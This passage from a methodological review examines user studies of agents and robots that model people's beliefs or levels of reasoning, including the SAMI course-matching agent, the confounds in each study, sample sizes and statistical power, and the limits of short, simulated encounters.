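Users can also correct a model of themselves directly. *ToM4AI 2026*, a collection of workshop papers (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), includes an account by Kim, Islam and Goel of SAMI, an agent that introduces students on an online course to others with similar interests. SAMI has served more than 11,000 users over ten semesters. If a student writes that they work in Atlanta but were born in Seoul, SAMI may record Seoul as their current home. When the student objects, SAMI can trace the mistake to the original post, change the record and explain what went wrong. This doesn't require deeper nesting, but the user has to notice the mistake, which is harder if the mistake concerns what they think of the agent. The paper doesn't compare SAMI with an alternative.

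### What changed along with the model

Few of these studies changed only the model of the person, which an experiment must do to show that a better model helps.

| Study | People analysed | Change to the model of the person | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callaghan and colleagues | 30 | level 2 instead of level 0 | the wording of the feedback |
| *GOMA* | 12 | relevance of facts to the person's goal | the number and content of messages |
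| Angelopoulos and colleagues | 110 | beliefs, wishes, both or neither | the script and the robot's route |
| Natarajan and colleagues | 25 | estimated compliance | the depth of search and choice of interventions |
| Tian and colleagues | 10 | estimated level | the limit on risk |
| Zhang and colleagues | 68 | beliefs inferred from actions and messages | the agent's resulting actions and messages |

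Some of these changes are hard to avoid, since a model can help people only by changing what a robot says or does. But researchers can often give a baseline the same abilities without the model, as Callaghan and colleagues tried to do. The user study of NestRL, discussed earlier, has a similar weakness.

Only the card-sorting study and the NestRL study compared a level-2 machine with a shallower one. The others mostly tested whether it helps to model the person at all, or to estimate something about them during the task. None of the studies gave people a choice of otherwise identical partners at levels 1, 2 and 3, which a designer would need to decide how many levels to use.

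Sample size affects the positive and negative results differently. By a standard calculation, a study in which everyone tries two versions of a robot needs about 34 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. For the same chance with 12 people, the difference would have to be about 0.9 standard deviations, and with ten people about 1. A small study that finds a difference is therefore likely to overstate it. With 68 people, Zhang and colleagues could probably have detected a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations, so their null result for team performance is harder to attribute to a small sample.

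All of these tasks took place on a screen or in a simulator, where a collision means only a lost point. People may take chances there that they would not take with a real car. Angelopoulos and colleagues cite one study in which people enjoyed and trusted a robot more in person than online, and another in which the setting made little difference.

The encounters were also short. Participants drove against each of Tian and colleagues' planners three times, and played two rounds with each of Natarajan and colleagues' robots. In the driving studies where people learned to stop yielding, they met the same car a dozen times or more. A robot that estimates someone's level or compliance in the first few minutes may be measuring how they treat an unfamiliar machine, so it would have to keep updating that estimate as they get to know it.
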